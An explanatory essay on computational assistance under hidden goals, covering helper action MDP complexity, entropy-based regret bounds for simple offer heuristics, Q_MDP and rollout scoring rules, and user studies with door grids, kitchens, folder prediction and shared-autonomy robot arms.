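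A designer may care more about the worst case than the average. The regret of an assistant in a helper action MDP is the number of offers the human rejects, because the human would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal. If the human has one acceptable action per state and goal, and the environment is deterministic, each goal corresponds to a single path from the starting state. These paths form a tree, and the lowest possible worst-case regret equals the tree's rank.

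A leaf has rank 0. Any other node has the same rank as its highest-ranked child, or one more if two or more children tie for the highest rank. Suppose a person is looking for one of three files, and before each click the assistant offers one item as a shortcut. The ranks are in parentheses:

```
Documents (1)
├── Work (1)
│   ├── Report (0)
│   └── Budget (0)
└── Home (0)
    └── Photos (0)
```

Work has two children of rank 0, so its rank is 1. Home has only one child, so its rank is 0. Documents has a single highest-ranked child, Work, so its rank is also 1.

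The best policy is to offer the child with the highest rank. If the person accepts Work, the assistant can make at most one mistake, in choosing between Report and Budget. If the person rejects Work, the assistant has made its one mistake, and only Photos is left. An assistant that offered Home first could be wrong twice. If Home contained a second file, the two folders would tie and Documents would have rank 2, because whichever folder the assistant offered, the person might want the other one, and then whichever file in it the assistant didn't offer. A folder can contain many goals and still have a low rank. One that directly contains a thousand files has rank 1, because after one wrong offer the person's own click reveals which file they want.

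An algorithm can compute the ranks from the leaves upward, visiting each node once. The number of nodes in the tree is at most the number of goals times the length of the longest path. Minimizing worst-case regret is therefore in P for this class of problems.

Minimizing worst-case regret in a deterministic environment becomes NP-complete once the human can have two acceptable actions, and it remains so for any larger fixed limit k on their number. In the door grid the limit is two, since at most two doors lead along a shortest route to any object. For a version where the human starts in the bottom left corner, Fern and Tadepalli describe a policy that is wrong at most once, whereas an assistant that first opens the door to the right may be wrong twice.

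Fern and Tadepalli show that this problem is in NP by proving that an optimal plan is short enough to check. For a human with a particular goal, the plan can continue in only one way after they accept an offer and in at most k ways after they reject one. A simple policy leads to at most log₂|G| rejections, where |G| is the number of goals, so an optimal plan does too. Each goal therefore accounts for at most k^(log₂|G|) = |G|^(log₂ k) branches, and the whole plan has at most |G|^(1 + log₂ k). With two acceptable actions (k = 2) and a thousand goals, the plan has at most a million branches, however many steps the task takes.

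The proof that the problem is NP-hard reuses the formula game, but the assistant now sets every variable. The human accepts every value, except that they reject the last one if the hidden clause is false. The assistant can therefore guarantee zero regret exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true. If each clause has three terms, deciding whether such an assignment exists is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Minimizing expected regret is also NP-hard for these humans. Fern and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that it is in NP.

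### Hard cases and realistic ones

These theorems are about the hardest problems in each class. Fern and colleagues call the problems in their first proof "quite pathological" compared with those likely to arise in practice, because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. A person walking toward food, by contrast, usually gives evidence of that goal at every step.

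*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024), by Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, shows how much such evidence can help in latent MDPs, which are collections of MDPs with the true one hidden, as in a hidden-goal MDP. Planning is PSPACE-hard in general, but it becomes easier if the probabilities of what happens next always differ by at least δ between any two of the MDPs. The decision-maker can then identify the true MDP, with error probability at most ε, after a number of steps proportional to log(L/ε)/δ², where L is the number of MDPs.

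For an error of 1%, going from 10 goals to 1,000 increases this number by only two-thirds, while halving δ quadruples it. So the number of goals matters much less than how clearly people's actions distinguish them. Chen and colleagues give a planning algorithm whose running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than a polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

Their requirement is too strict for many assistance problems. When the human in the door grid is several cells southwest of both the food and the gold, they behave the same way whichever they want, so δ is 0. But the same doors are then useful for both goals, so the assistant does not yet need to tell the goals apart. The planning algorithm also works under the weaker condition that the MDPs become distinguishable while the decision-maker follows an optimal policy.

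Chen and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could be much faster than theirs, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that results that relied on it may still be true but no longer have a proof. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is still far from polynomial. Fern and Tadepalli's completeness theorems do not depend on the hypothesis, so they are unaffected.

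Another reason for caution is that the formula proof concerns exact optimality. With 50 clauses and 20 universal variables, a false formula can still allow an expected reward within about 0.00000002 of 1. The proof depends on this difference, which no user would notice. Bovy and colleagues show that POMDPs stay PSPACE-hard even if the decision-maker sees the true state with probability ½ at every step. Their argument relies on the case where the decision-maker never sees the state, which has a probability of about one in a million over 20 steps. However, accepting an approximate solution does not remove the difficulty in general, since Chen and colleagues cite proofs that even near-optimal planning is PSPACE-hard for POMDPs as a class.

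In practice, a problem's size can be a more immediate obstacle than its complexity class. Fern and colleagues compare their folder assistant with the earlier handwashing system for people with dementia. The handwashing model had 1,280 states, few enough to solve exactly. The folder model had about 200 million, and because the assistant kept updating its model of the user, it would have had to solve the POMDP again after every user action.

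Fortnow argues in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that NP-completeness is now "a starting point to try other approaches", because good tools exist for many practical cases of NP-complete problems. The helper action MDP suggests where to look for such cases in assistance, since people can often ignore a bad suggestion, and their actions reveal what they want.

Some realistic tasks resemble the formula game. For example, an assistant may have to book a trip before the traveler has shown what the trip is for. Each booking restricts the later ones, and the assistant gets evidence of the trip's purpose only after it has made the bookings. The usual remedy is to ask the traveler, but the formula game has no action for asking. If it did, one truthful answer about the hidden clause would leave the assistant with an ordinary MDP, which it could solve in polynomial time.

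## Why a simple rule loses little when help can be ignored

In a helper action MDP, the human can ignore a bad offer at no cost, but finding the best assistant policy is still PSPACE-complete. Fern and Tadepalli found a simple rule that never plans ahead and still keeps the expected number of refused offers at or below the logarithm of the number of goals. Fern and colleagues later named it the coarsened posterior heuristic. At each step, the assistant:

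- keeps every goal that is still possible given what it has seen;
- weighs these goals by their prior probabilities;
- offers the action that is acceptable for goals with the largest total weight.

The rule drops a goal if the human takes an action that is unacceptable for that goal, or refuses an offer that is acceptable for it. A full Bayesian belief would also give more weight to goals that made the human's choices likely. The rule leaves out this weighting, which is why the posterior is "coarsened". The designer therefore needs to know which actions the human finds acceptable, but not how often the human chooses each one.

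### Why each refusal halves the possibilities

Regret here is the number of refused offers. Suppose the goals still possible have a total prior probability of m, and the assistant's offer is acceptable for goals with a total prior probability of p.

If p is at least m/2, a refusal rules out all of those goals and leaves at most m/2. If p is less than m/2, the human's own choice leaves less than m/2, because the goals for which it is acceptable total at most p. If they totaled more, the assistant would have offered that choice instead.

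After n refusals, the remaining goals have a total prior probability of at most (1/2)ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so P(g) ≤ (1/2)ⁿ, which means that

n ≤ −log₂ P(g)

Averaging over goals gives a bound on expected regret:

expected refusals ≤ −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g) = H(P)

H(P), the entropy of the prior, measures the assistant's uncertainty about the goal in bits. It is 0 when the assistant knows the goal and log₂|G| when all |G| goals are equally likely.

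For example, suppose the assistant again offers shortcuts to a person looking for a file, now with four possible files:

```
Documents
├── Report (1/2)
└── Other
    ├── Budget (1/4)
    └── Old
        ├── Photos (1/8)
        └── Letters (1/8)
```

At every level the two items are equally likely. Suppose the assistant always offers the upper one.

| File | Prior | Most refusals the bound allows | Actual refusals |
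|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Budget | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Photos | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Letters | 1/8 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 0.875 |

The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, or on the length of the task. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the human refuses at most nine offers, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000. Nine refusals are almost half of all offers in the 20-step task, but only a small loss in the 2,000-step task.

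In the file example, the person has only one acceptable click at each level, so the earlier clicks were certain given any file that is still possible. The coarsened posterior therefore equals the full belief. This makes the heuristic optimal for such a person, so no policy can average fewer than 0.875 refusals here. When several actions are acceptable, planning ahead can reduce the average number of refusals by at most H(P).

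### When the prior is wrong

The assistant may have the wrong prior. If it uses P′ when the true distribution is P, the same proof limits the refusals for goal g to −log₂ P′(g). Expected regret is then at most

H(P) + KL(P ‖ P′)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(g) log₂(P(g)/P′(g)), which measures how far P′ is from P. If the assistant had the four file probabilities in reverse order, the bound would rise from 1.75 to 2.625. With a uniform prior, it would be 2 for every file. In general, a uniform prior guarantees at most log₂|G| refusals whatever the true goal is, so a designer who knows nothing about the goals can still limit the number of refusals. There is no guarantee if the prior gives the true goal zero probability.

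Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, had already found bounds of this form for a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels. They too bound the expected number of mistakes by an entropy, and add a penalty if the learner's prior differs from the true one.

### How much better could any policy do?

Fern and Tadepalli also prove that no policy can do much better in every case. For example, a user may be looking for one of 1,024 equally likely files in folders that split in two at each level. Finding the file takes ten clicks, and before each click the assistant has an even chance of offering the wrong item. Any policy therefore averages five refusals, or log₂|G|/2.

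This leaves a factor of two between the lower bound and the guarantee of log₂|G|. Part of this gap depends on what the designer wants to minimize. If the assistant's offers are deterministic, there is always one file for which the person refuses all ten, so the worst-case guarantee cannot be improved. If the assistant flips a coin at each level, the person refuses five offers on average, whichever file they want. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomizing can at most halve the worst-case expected number of mistakes in yes-or-no prediction.

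Fern and colleagues left the gap for expected regret under a known prior as an open problem. There seems to be no published solution, but the gap closes if the assistant uses its full belief instead of the coarsened one. The argument compares the chance of a mistake with the information the learner expects to gain, an idea from Haussler and colleagues.

Let p now be the probability, under the full belief, that the human accepts the assistant's best offer. The chance of a refusal is 1 − p, and the human's response gives at least 2(1 − p) bits of information about the goal on average:

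- If p ≥ 1/2, learning whether the human accepts gives −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is at least 2(1 − p).
- If p < 1/2, every action is acceptable for goals with a total probability of at most p. Whatever the human does therefore gives at least −log₂ p bits, which is more than 2(1 − p).

The assistant cannot learn more than H(P) bits about the goal on average, so the expected number of refusals is at most H(P)/2. When all goals are equally likely, this upper bound equals the lower bound of log₂|G|/2. The file example also reaches the upper bound, with 0.875 expected refusals and an H(P) of 1.75 bits.

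The coarsened heuristic can do worse than this. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and before the first offer the assistant hears a request through a speech recognizer that is right 90% of the time. An assistant with a full belief acts on the request and has a 10% chance of a refusal. The heuristic ignores the request because both goals are still possible. If it happens to break the tie against the request each time, it has a 90% chance of a refusal, close to the entropy bound of 1. However, the heuristic doesn't need accurate probabilities for the recognizer's errors and the human's choices, which the full belief requires.

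### Offers as predictions

Fern and colleagues note that an offer is a prediction of what the human will do. In the 1980s, Nick Littlestone introduced a framework for such predictions, in which a learner predicts a label, sees the correct one, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. The learner knows only that the labels come from some function in a class F. The halving algorithm predicts the label given by most of the functions consistent with the labels seen so far. As *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) explains, it makes at most log|F| mistakes. With a uniform prior, the coarsened posterior heuristic is a form of halving with goals in place of functions.

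Assistance differs in that several actions can be acceptable at once. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a similar setting, where after each answer the learner finds out whether it was acceptable and sees one acceptable answer. A refused offer followed by the human's own action gives the same information. The paper gives the exact number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, and shows that it is at most log₂ of the number of hypotheses. The exact number can be a tighter bound than log₂|G| because it depends on how the sets of acceptable actions overlap. But it assumes that an adversary picks the hardest possible sequence of situations, whereas the situations in a helper action MDP follow its dynamics.

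### If the human refuses good help

The halving proof relies on the human accepting every acceptable offer. Suppose a person is filing receipts by client, and is happy to put each client's receipts in either a year folder or a project folder. The assistant offers the project folder, but the person doesn't notice and uses the year folder. According to the model, someone filing by client would have accepted the offer, so the heuristic drops that goal even though it is the true one.

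The designer could stop drawing conclusions from refusals, and rule out a goal only if the human's own action is unacceptable for it. This keeps the true goal from being ruled out, but a mistake may no longer halve the number of possible goals. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a learner in this position. It sees a correct answer each time but never finds out whether its own answer was correct. They prove that always choosing the answer with the most support can lead to as many as |G| − 1 mistakes.

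Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, and the assistant offers an action that is acceptable for all of them except the true one. The human instead takes an action that is acceptable for every goal except one of the wrong ones. Both actions had equal support, so the assistant had no reason to prefer the human's, and seeing it lets the assistant rule out only one goal. This can happen 999 times. If the assistant could trust refusals, the first one would have revealed the true goal.

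Joshi and colleagues restore the logarithmic bound with a different weighting. Every goal starts with a weight of 1, and the assistant offers the action with the most weight behind it. After the human acts, the assistant updates each goal:

- If the human's action is unacceptable for the goal, its weight becomes 0.
- If the human's action is acceptable but the offer was not, its weight doubles.
- If both are acceptable, its weight stays the same.

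The total weight never grows, because the offer had at least as much weight behind it as the human's action. Each unacceptable offer doubles the weight of the true goal, so after M such offers 2^M ≤ |G|. With 1,000 goals, the assistant makes at most nine unacceptable offers. The human can still ignore any number of acceptable offers, and the benefits of those offers are lost whatever the assistant does.

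If the assistant can offer k actions at once, a similar method guarantees that at most log_(k+1)|G| sets of offers contain nothing acceptable. With 1,000 goals, a program that suggests three folders at a time would fail to include an acceptable one at most four times.

People may also reject help for reasons unrelated to the goal. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the person can take any action after receiving advice and may have unknown biases, which the assistant has to infer along with the reward function. A rejection could then be evidence of a bias, so counting the remaining goals is no longer enough.

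### If the human acts against the goal

Suppose a person has 20 receipts to file, either by client or by date, and no receipt goes in the same folder under both schemes. The person is filing by client but puts the first receipt in a date folder by mistake. The heuristic drops the true goal and offers a date folder for the second receipt. The person refuses and uses the client folder, so the heuristic drops the other goal too. With no goals left, it has no basis for making an offer on the remaining 18 receipts.

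A softer version of Joshi and colleagues' weighting can recover because no goal's weight ever reaches zero. For example, it could multiply a goal's weight by 1.5 if the offer is unacceptable for that goal, and halve the weight if the human's action is unacceptable for it.

| Receipt | Offer | Person's choice | Weight of "client" afterwards | Weight of "date" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client | Date (a slip) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
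| 2 | Date | Client | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Date (a tie) | Client | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Client | Client | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The slip leads to at most two bad offers, and the assistant offers the right folder for the remaining receipts as long as the person makes no more mistakes. With these settings, Joshi and colleagues' theorem limits unacceptable offers to 2k + 2 log₂|G|, where k is the number of slips, or 25 offers for 1,000 goals and three slips. This is a much weaker guarantee than the limit of nine, but occasional slips no longer ruin the whole episode.

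This still assumes that the designer has the right set of acceptable actions for the true goal. If none of the listed goals describes what the person will accept, it matters much more whether the assistant can tell a bad offer from one the person overlooked. Pour and colleagues give an example with only three hypotheses in which a learner that never finds out whether its answers were acceptable has regret of at least T/9 after T rounds, measured against the best-fitting hypothesis. They also prove that when a learner does find out, its regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of T, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

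### If bad offers slow the human down

In the file example, the person accepts 0.875 offers on average and refuses the same number. Suppose each accepted offer saves one second and each refused offer takes c seconds to read and dismiss. The average saving is 0.875 × (1 − c) seconds, so the person is better off without the assistant if c is more than 1. The entropy bound on the number of refusals still holds, but it no longer shows that the assistant is useful.

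One remedy is to let the assistant stay silent. If an accepted offer saves one second and a rejected one wastes c seconds, an offer with probability p of being accepted saves p − c(1 − p) seconds on average. It therefore saves time only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a rejected offer wastes two seconds, the assistant should be more than two-thirds sure that the person will accept before it interrupts. In the file example, it would wait until the person's clicks had revealed the file, when it could no longer help.

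Offers can also differ in how much they save. Fern and colleagues note that the entropy bound must then be multiplied by the largest possible saving. Their proof that the heuristic is optimal when the human has only one acceptable action covers only offers that all save the same amount.

### Beyond helper action MDPs

Fern and colleagues report no similar guarantees for general hidden-goal MDPs, and a bound that depends only on the number of goals is impossible. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, the human behaves the same way under both, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 at each step if its action suits the goal. The assistant doesn't see its rewards, so it learns nothing about the goal and loses T/2 on average over T steps. This can't happen in a helper action MDP, because each mistake that loses reward also reveals something about the goal.

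A different limit appears in repeated assistance games, where the human and the assistant both learn and the goal can change every round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds under any learning algorithm if the human has fewer actions than there are goals and each new goal can be chosen in response to what the players have done. In some games with two human actions, the loss averages at least one-sixth of a reward per round.

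## Simple rules for choosing help, and tests with people

People can't always ignore bad help. If a kitchen assistant fetches the wrong ingredient, someone has to put it back. The assistant then has to weigh the good an action would do under one goal against the harm under another, and the bounds for helper action MDPs no longer apply. For such cases Fern and colleagues use a simple loop:

1. After each human action, update the belief over goals.
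2. Score every action the assistant could take, including doing nothing.
3. Take the action with the highest score.

Exact scores would require solving the POMDP, so Fern and colleagues use scores that are easier to compute and mostly ignore the value of gathering information. They argue that this often works in assistance because people reveal their goals by pursuing them, even if the assistant does nothing.

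### Averaging over known goals

If the assistant knew the goal θ, it would face an ordinary MDP, in which each of its actions a in state s has a Q-value, Q_θ(s, a). The Q_MDP rule averages these values, weighted by the belief b:

score(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a)

The assistant can compute the Q-values before it meets the human. In the door grid this means solving three small MDPs, one for each object. During the task it only has to update its belief and average the Q-values. The rule comes from general work on POMDPs, and roboticists usually cite *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) as its source.

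For example, a human in the door grid wants either food three cells east or wood three cells north, and the assistant assigns food a probability of 0.4. An assistant that knew the goal could open every door, so the total reward would be 0 if the first door is right and −1 if it is wrong. The east door scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 and the north door scores −0.4, so the assistant opens the north door.

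The average uses a different follow-up plan for each goal, but the assistant could carry out the right one only if it learned the goal immediately after its first action. Q_MDP therefore assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step. Since knowing the goal cannot reduce the best possible reward, the score is at least as high as the true value and often higher. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the approximation optimistic and "rarely tight for typical POMDPs", although it is exact in their class of games, where the human's first action can identify the goal.

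This optimism can lead to bad decisions. In the earlier example with left and right moves, helping with A after one left move ends the episode and is worth 5/11, or about 0.45. Watching another move subtracts c from the reward. Q_MDP assumes that the next move will reveal the person's goal and that the assistant will then earn 1, so it gives waiting a score of 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the score is 0.7 and the assistant waits. But the next move is only weak evidence of the goal, and waiting is worth about 0.26 even if the assistant plans perfectly from then on.

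Q_MDP can make this mistake repeatedly. With c = 0.3, it waits until one goal has a probability of at least 0.85. With no time limit, it watches about 2.2 more moves on average, and its expected reward is only about 0.12.

The problem arises because the score for waiting is far too high, while the score for helping is exact because helping ends the episode. In the door grid, the assistant keeps opening doors whatever it does first, so the optimism raises all the scores by similar amounts and affects the choice less.

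Q_MDP also assigns no value to the information gained by asking questions. If asking the human a question has the same penalty as waiting for one step, Q_MDP scores them equally, even if the answer would reveal the goal and waiting would reveal nothing.

### Letting the human finish alone

Policy rollout assumes almost the opposite, that the assistant acts once and never helps again. For each possible goal, it simulates the effect of an action and then lets the modeled human finish the task alone. It averages several such runs for each goal and weights the averages by the belief, as before.

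In the door example, the human has two doors left to open if the assistant opens the right door first, and three if it opens a wrong one. The east door scores 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−3) = −2.6 and the north door scores −2.4. These scores are much lower than the Q_MDP scores, but the difference between the doors is the same, so the assistant still chooses the north door.

The two rules can differ on whether to help now or later. Suppose the human needs flour with probability p. Fetching it saves the human one action if they need it, and adds one if they don't and have to put it back. The expected saving is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Rollout treats this as the assistant's only chance to help, so the assistant fetches the flour whenever p is above ½. Q_MDP assumes the assistant can let the human do something else useful, learn the goal, and then fetch the flour only if the human needs it. Waiting then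 has an expected saving of p, which is more than 2p − 1 unless p is 1, so the assistant waits even when p is 0.95.

Fern and colleagues saw this difference in their kitchen experiment. The rollout assistant acted more readily, while the Q_MDP assistant tended to wait until its belief strongly favored one goal.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Sparse sampling plans a small number of steps ahead, d, and then uses one of the simpler scores, Q_MDP or rollout. To evaluate an action, the assistant draws a goal from its belief, simulates the human's reply and the resulting state, and updates its belief accordingly. It does this b times, and from each simulated situation it evaluates all its actions in the same way until it reaches depth d. Because the search includes changes in belief, the assistant can value an action for what it would reveal about the human's goal.

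One step of lookahead corrects the mistake in the left/right example. With probability 0.66 the next move is to the left, and the assistant can then help with A for an expected reward of 0.75. Otherwise the move is to the right, and Q_MDP again gives waiting its inflated score of 0.7.

| Method of scoring, with c = 0.3 | Help with A now | Watch another move |
|---|---|---|
| Q_MDP | 0.45 | 0.70 |
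| One step of lookahead, then Q_MDP | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Exact value | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The lookahead score for waiting is still too high, but no longer high enough to change the decision. (The table assumes enough samples to make sampling error negligible.)

With enough depth and samples, the scores come as close as desired to the exact values. But each extra step multiplies the work by the number of assistant actions times the number of samples per action. In the door grid the assistant has five actions, so with two samples per action, each step makes the search about ten times as large. Because the work grows exponentially with depth, an assistant that has to respond quickly can look only a few steps ahead.

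### Doors and recipes

Fern and colleagues tested these rules on 12 graduate students in computer science at Oregon State University, each in a single session. In the first task, the doorman domain, participants moved through the door grid to fetch wood, food or gold. For each trial, the program showed the participant a goal and chose Q_MDP or rollout at random. The assistant started with a Boltzmann-rational model of the participant and updated it after each trial using the participant's moves.

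In the second task, participants cooked one of eight dishes in a simulated kitchen. Two shelves with doors held three ingredients each. Participants could fetch the ingredients in any order but had to mix them before heating them. The assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, and it could take several of these actions before the participant's next turn. It could not put ingredients back on the shelf, and it could not pour them into the bowl because nobody could undo pouring.

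| Task | Scoring rule | Human actions needed without help | Human actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doors | Q_MDP | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen | Rollout | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen | Q_MDP | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

In the door grid, an assistant that opened doors at random would save 25%, and one that knew the goal would save 78%. Even the latter could not save 100%, because the participant always opened the first door. Rollout therefore covered a little over half of the gap between these two, and Q_MDP a little under half. Rollout's small lead here may come from the human model, since Rollout used the updated model while Q_MDP kept the original one. In the kitchen, neither assistant updated its model, so the difference of ten percentage points is better evidence about the scoring rules.

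The figures for work without help are the minimum number of actions needed, not measurements of people working alone. Fern and colleagues point out that this makes the savings conservative, since people would probably have needed more. Some participants took the same route whatever the assistant did, and others changed their route to use an open door. Even when people took indirect routes, the assistant saved about half of the actions.

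The test with twelve students shows that the loop can work with real people who don't follow the model exactly, and the reduction in actions is too large to be explained by lucky guesses about doors. But the participants were young computer scientists carrying out goals that a program had given them. The results are weak evidence of how well the loop would work for people with dementia, for example, or people who change their minds halfway through a task. Counting actions also leaves out the time people need to notice what the assistant has done and decide how to respond.

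### Does more planning help?

Fern and colleagues tested deeper search with simulated humans in place of the participants, using behavior learned from the recorded sessions. The table gives computing time in seconds per assistant action.

| Scoring rule | Saving, doors | Time, doors | Saving, kitchen | Time, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout alone | 54.3% | 0.03 | 63.8% | 0.01 |
| Shallower search, 1 sample | 58.8% | 0.10 | 62.8% | 0.05 |
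| Shallower search, 2 samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.19 |
| Deeper search, 1 sample | 60.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.17 |
| Deeper search, 2 samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 1.00 |

In the door grid, the most thorough search saved eight percentage points more than rollout but took more than 80 times as long. In the kitchen, searching made no significant difference.

These conditions were unusually good for the search, because the simulated humans followed exactly the model it used to predict them. With real people, predictions several steps ahead would be less accurate, and the gain could be smaller. The result supports using simple rules in these two tasks, where people's actions soon reveal their goals. It doesn't show that planning is unnecessary when the assistant has to ask questions or wait a long time for evidence.

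### Predicting folders

The third test simulated users but drew on real records of office work. Bao and colleagues had earlier built a program that suggests three folders whenever a user opens or saves a file. The file window starts in the first suggested folder, so the user needs no clicks if that is the right one, and one click if either of the others is. Their program made one prediction per request and considered only folders the user had visited and the folders containing them.

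Fern and colleagues made two changes. Their assistant made new suggestions after every click, taking into account that the user had not accepted the previous ones. It also gave some probability to every folder in the system. The more often the user returned to old folders, the less probability it gave to unvisited ones. They replayed 810 requests in a hierarchy of 226 folders and chose suggestions by rollout.

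| Average clicks per request | One prediction | New predictions after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously visited folders | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Together, the two changes reduced the average by about 10%, from 1.37 to 1.23 clicks. Each change did much less alone. New predictions help little if the right folder is not among the candidates, and a wider set of candidates helps more if the assistant can narrow it down along the way. Bao and colleagues had reported an average of 2.6 clicks with the standard Windows file window. Most of the improvement over Windows therefore came from predicting the folder at all, and only a small part from responding to the user's clicks.

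The simulated user noticed every suggestion, accepted it whenever it shortened the path, and otherwise took the shortest route. The experiment shows how many clicks the assistant could save such a user, but not how often people would overlook a suggestion or whether a list that changes after every click would confuse them.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied Q_MDP, also called hindsight optimization, to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot knows which objects are on the table but not which one the person wants. The person's and the robot's commands both move the arm.

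The robot infers the goal from the joystick input. Let V_θ(x) be the lowest possible cost of reaching goal θ from position x, and Q_θ(x, u) the cost if the person first gives input u and then continues optimally. The probability of the input is

p(u | x, θ) = exp(V_θ(x) − Q_θ(x, u))

This has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational model, with each additional unit of wasted effort dividing the probability by e (about 2.7). The model assumes that people steer as if they had no assistance. The robot's belief depends only on the person's joystick input, not on the arm's movement. Otherwise the robot could move toward an object, treat its own movement as evidence that the person wanted that object, and grow increasingly confident.

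To choose its movement, the robot averages the cost of each movement over the possible goals. It calculates these costs as if the person were about to let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish the job, which is the reverse of rollout in the door grid. This makes the costs easy to compute and independent of the model of the person, so errors in that model affect only the belief. The robot can choose a new movement 50 times per second. By contrast, POMDP solvers for continuous actions took several seconds to select one, according to Javdani's *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (2017).

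The robot can help before it knows the goal. If two objects are ahead of the hand, one slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right, moving forward brings the hand closer to both. If the hand is exactly between them and each is equally likely to be the goal, the movements toward the two objects cancel out and the robot leaves the steering to the person.

Javdani and his co-authors acknowledge that Q_MDP never acts in order to gather information, but think it suits this task. People give input constantly, so the robot gets evidence without seeking it. A robot that did seek information might move the hand to a place where the person's next input would be most revealing, and people would probably find this frustrating.

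### Faster, but not always preferred

The first study had ten participants, all with experience in robotics. Each used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with Q_MDP and once with a method called blending. Blending predicts the most likely goal and adds movement toward it, giving more help as the hand approaches an object and none when the hand is far from every object.

With Q_MDP, participants finished significantly faster and used the joystick less, but they tended to prefer blending. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer Q_MDP). This preference was not statistically significant, but participants did feel significantly more in control with blending. One participant recognized that Q_MDP was faster but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

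Some people who preferred Q_MDP let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it toward the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements. The first group had adapted to the assistance, which the model assumes people don't do.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) then tested a harder task. The robot held a fork, and participants had to position it above one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they pressed a button to switch between moving and turning the fork. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and excluded one who did not understand the instructions. Each participant tried each of four methods five times: direct control, blending, Q_MDP, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose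 the bite itself.

Participants succeeded more often and finished faster with Q_MDP than with direct control or blending. Blending was no faster than direct control. On average, it gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds, while the whole task took only 18.5 seconds with Q_MDP. The hard part was turning the fork to point downward at the start, when the goal was still unclear. Q_MDP could help with this immediately because every bite required it.

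This time participants liked Q_MDP significantly more than blending and ranked it higher, although they again felt less in control. Neither rating differed significantly between Q_MDP and direct control, even though direct control was slower and less successful. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Full autonomy was also no more successful than Q_MDP. The robot sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite, and with Q_MDP some participants managed to correct the error. They had to work against the robot, which kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place. Its list of possible goals didn't include the true position, so joystick input could not lead it to the right belief.

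In a third study, 28 people wrapped gifts alongside a two-armed robot. The analysis left out two who did not follow directions. Each person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the robot had to avoid the box the person was working on. One version stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. Another predicted the person's next box and committed to a different one once it was 50% confident. The Q_MDP version kept updating its belief and could change course at any time.

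The Q_MDP robot never came within 8 centimeters of a participant's hand, which the researchers counted as a collision. Participants spent 0.5 seconds waiting for it, compared with 1.6 seconds with the fixed order. But it moved more slowly, and the job took 65.9 seconds, compared with 60.6 for the version that committed and 58.6 for the fixed order. Participants' ratings depended on whether a collision had occurred, not on the method.

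These studies show that helping under uncertainty can make a shared task faster, especially when the same help is useful for every goal. They also show that the reward in the model can leave out something people value. The robot optimized an objective based on distance, which did not include the feeling of control. That feeling may matter even more to people who rely on assistive arms. *SAPS* (2026) describes a study by Gopinath and colleagues with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Some participants preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

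### When the robot gets stuck

A few dozen participants can encounter only a small range of situations. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) instead searched for failures in simulation, using the public code for the robot arm. Each search tried 10,000 cases, varying the positions of the bottles on a table and the errors in a simulated person's steering, to find those where the robot took longest.

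Unsurprisingly, the robot often went to the wrong bottle when two were close together and the steering was poor. It could also fail even when the steering was almost perfect. If one bottle stood behind the other, the robot stopped at the first and stayed there while the simulated person kept steering toward the second.

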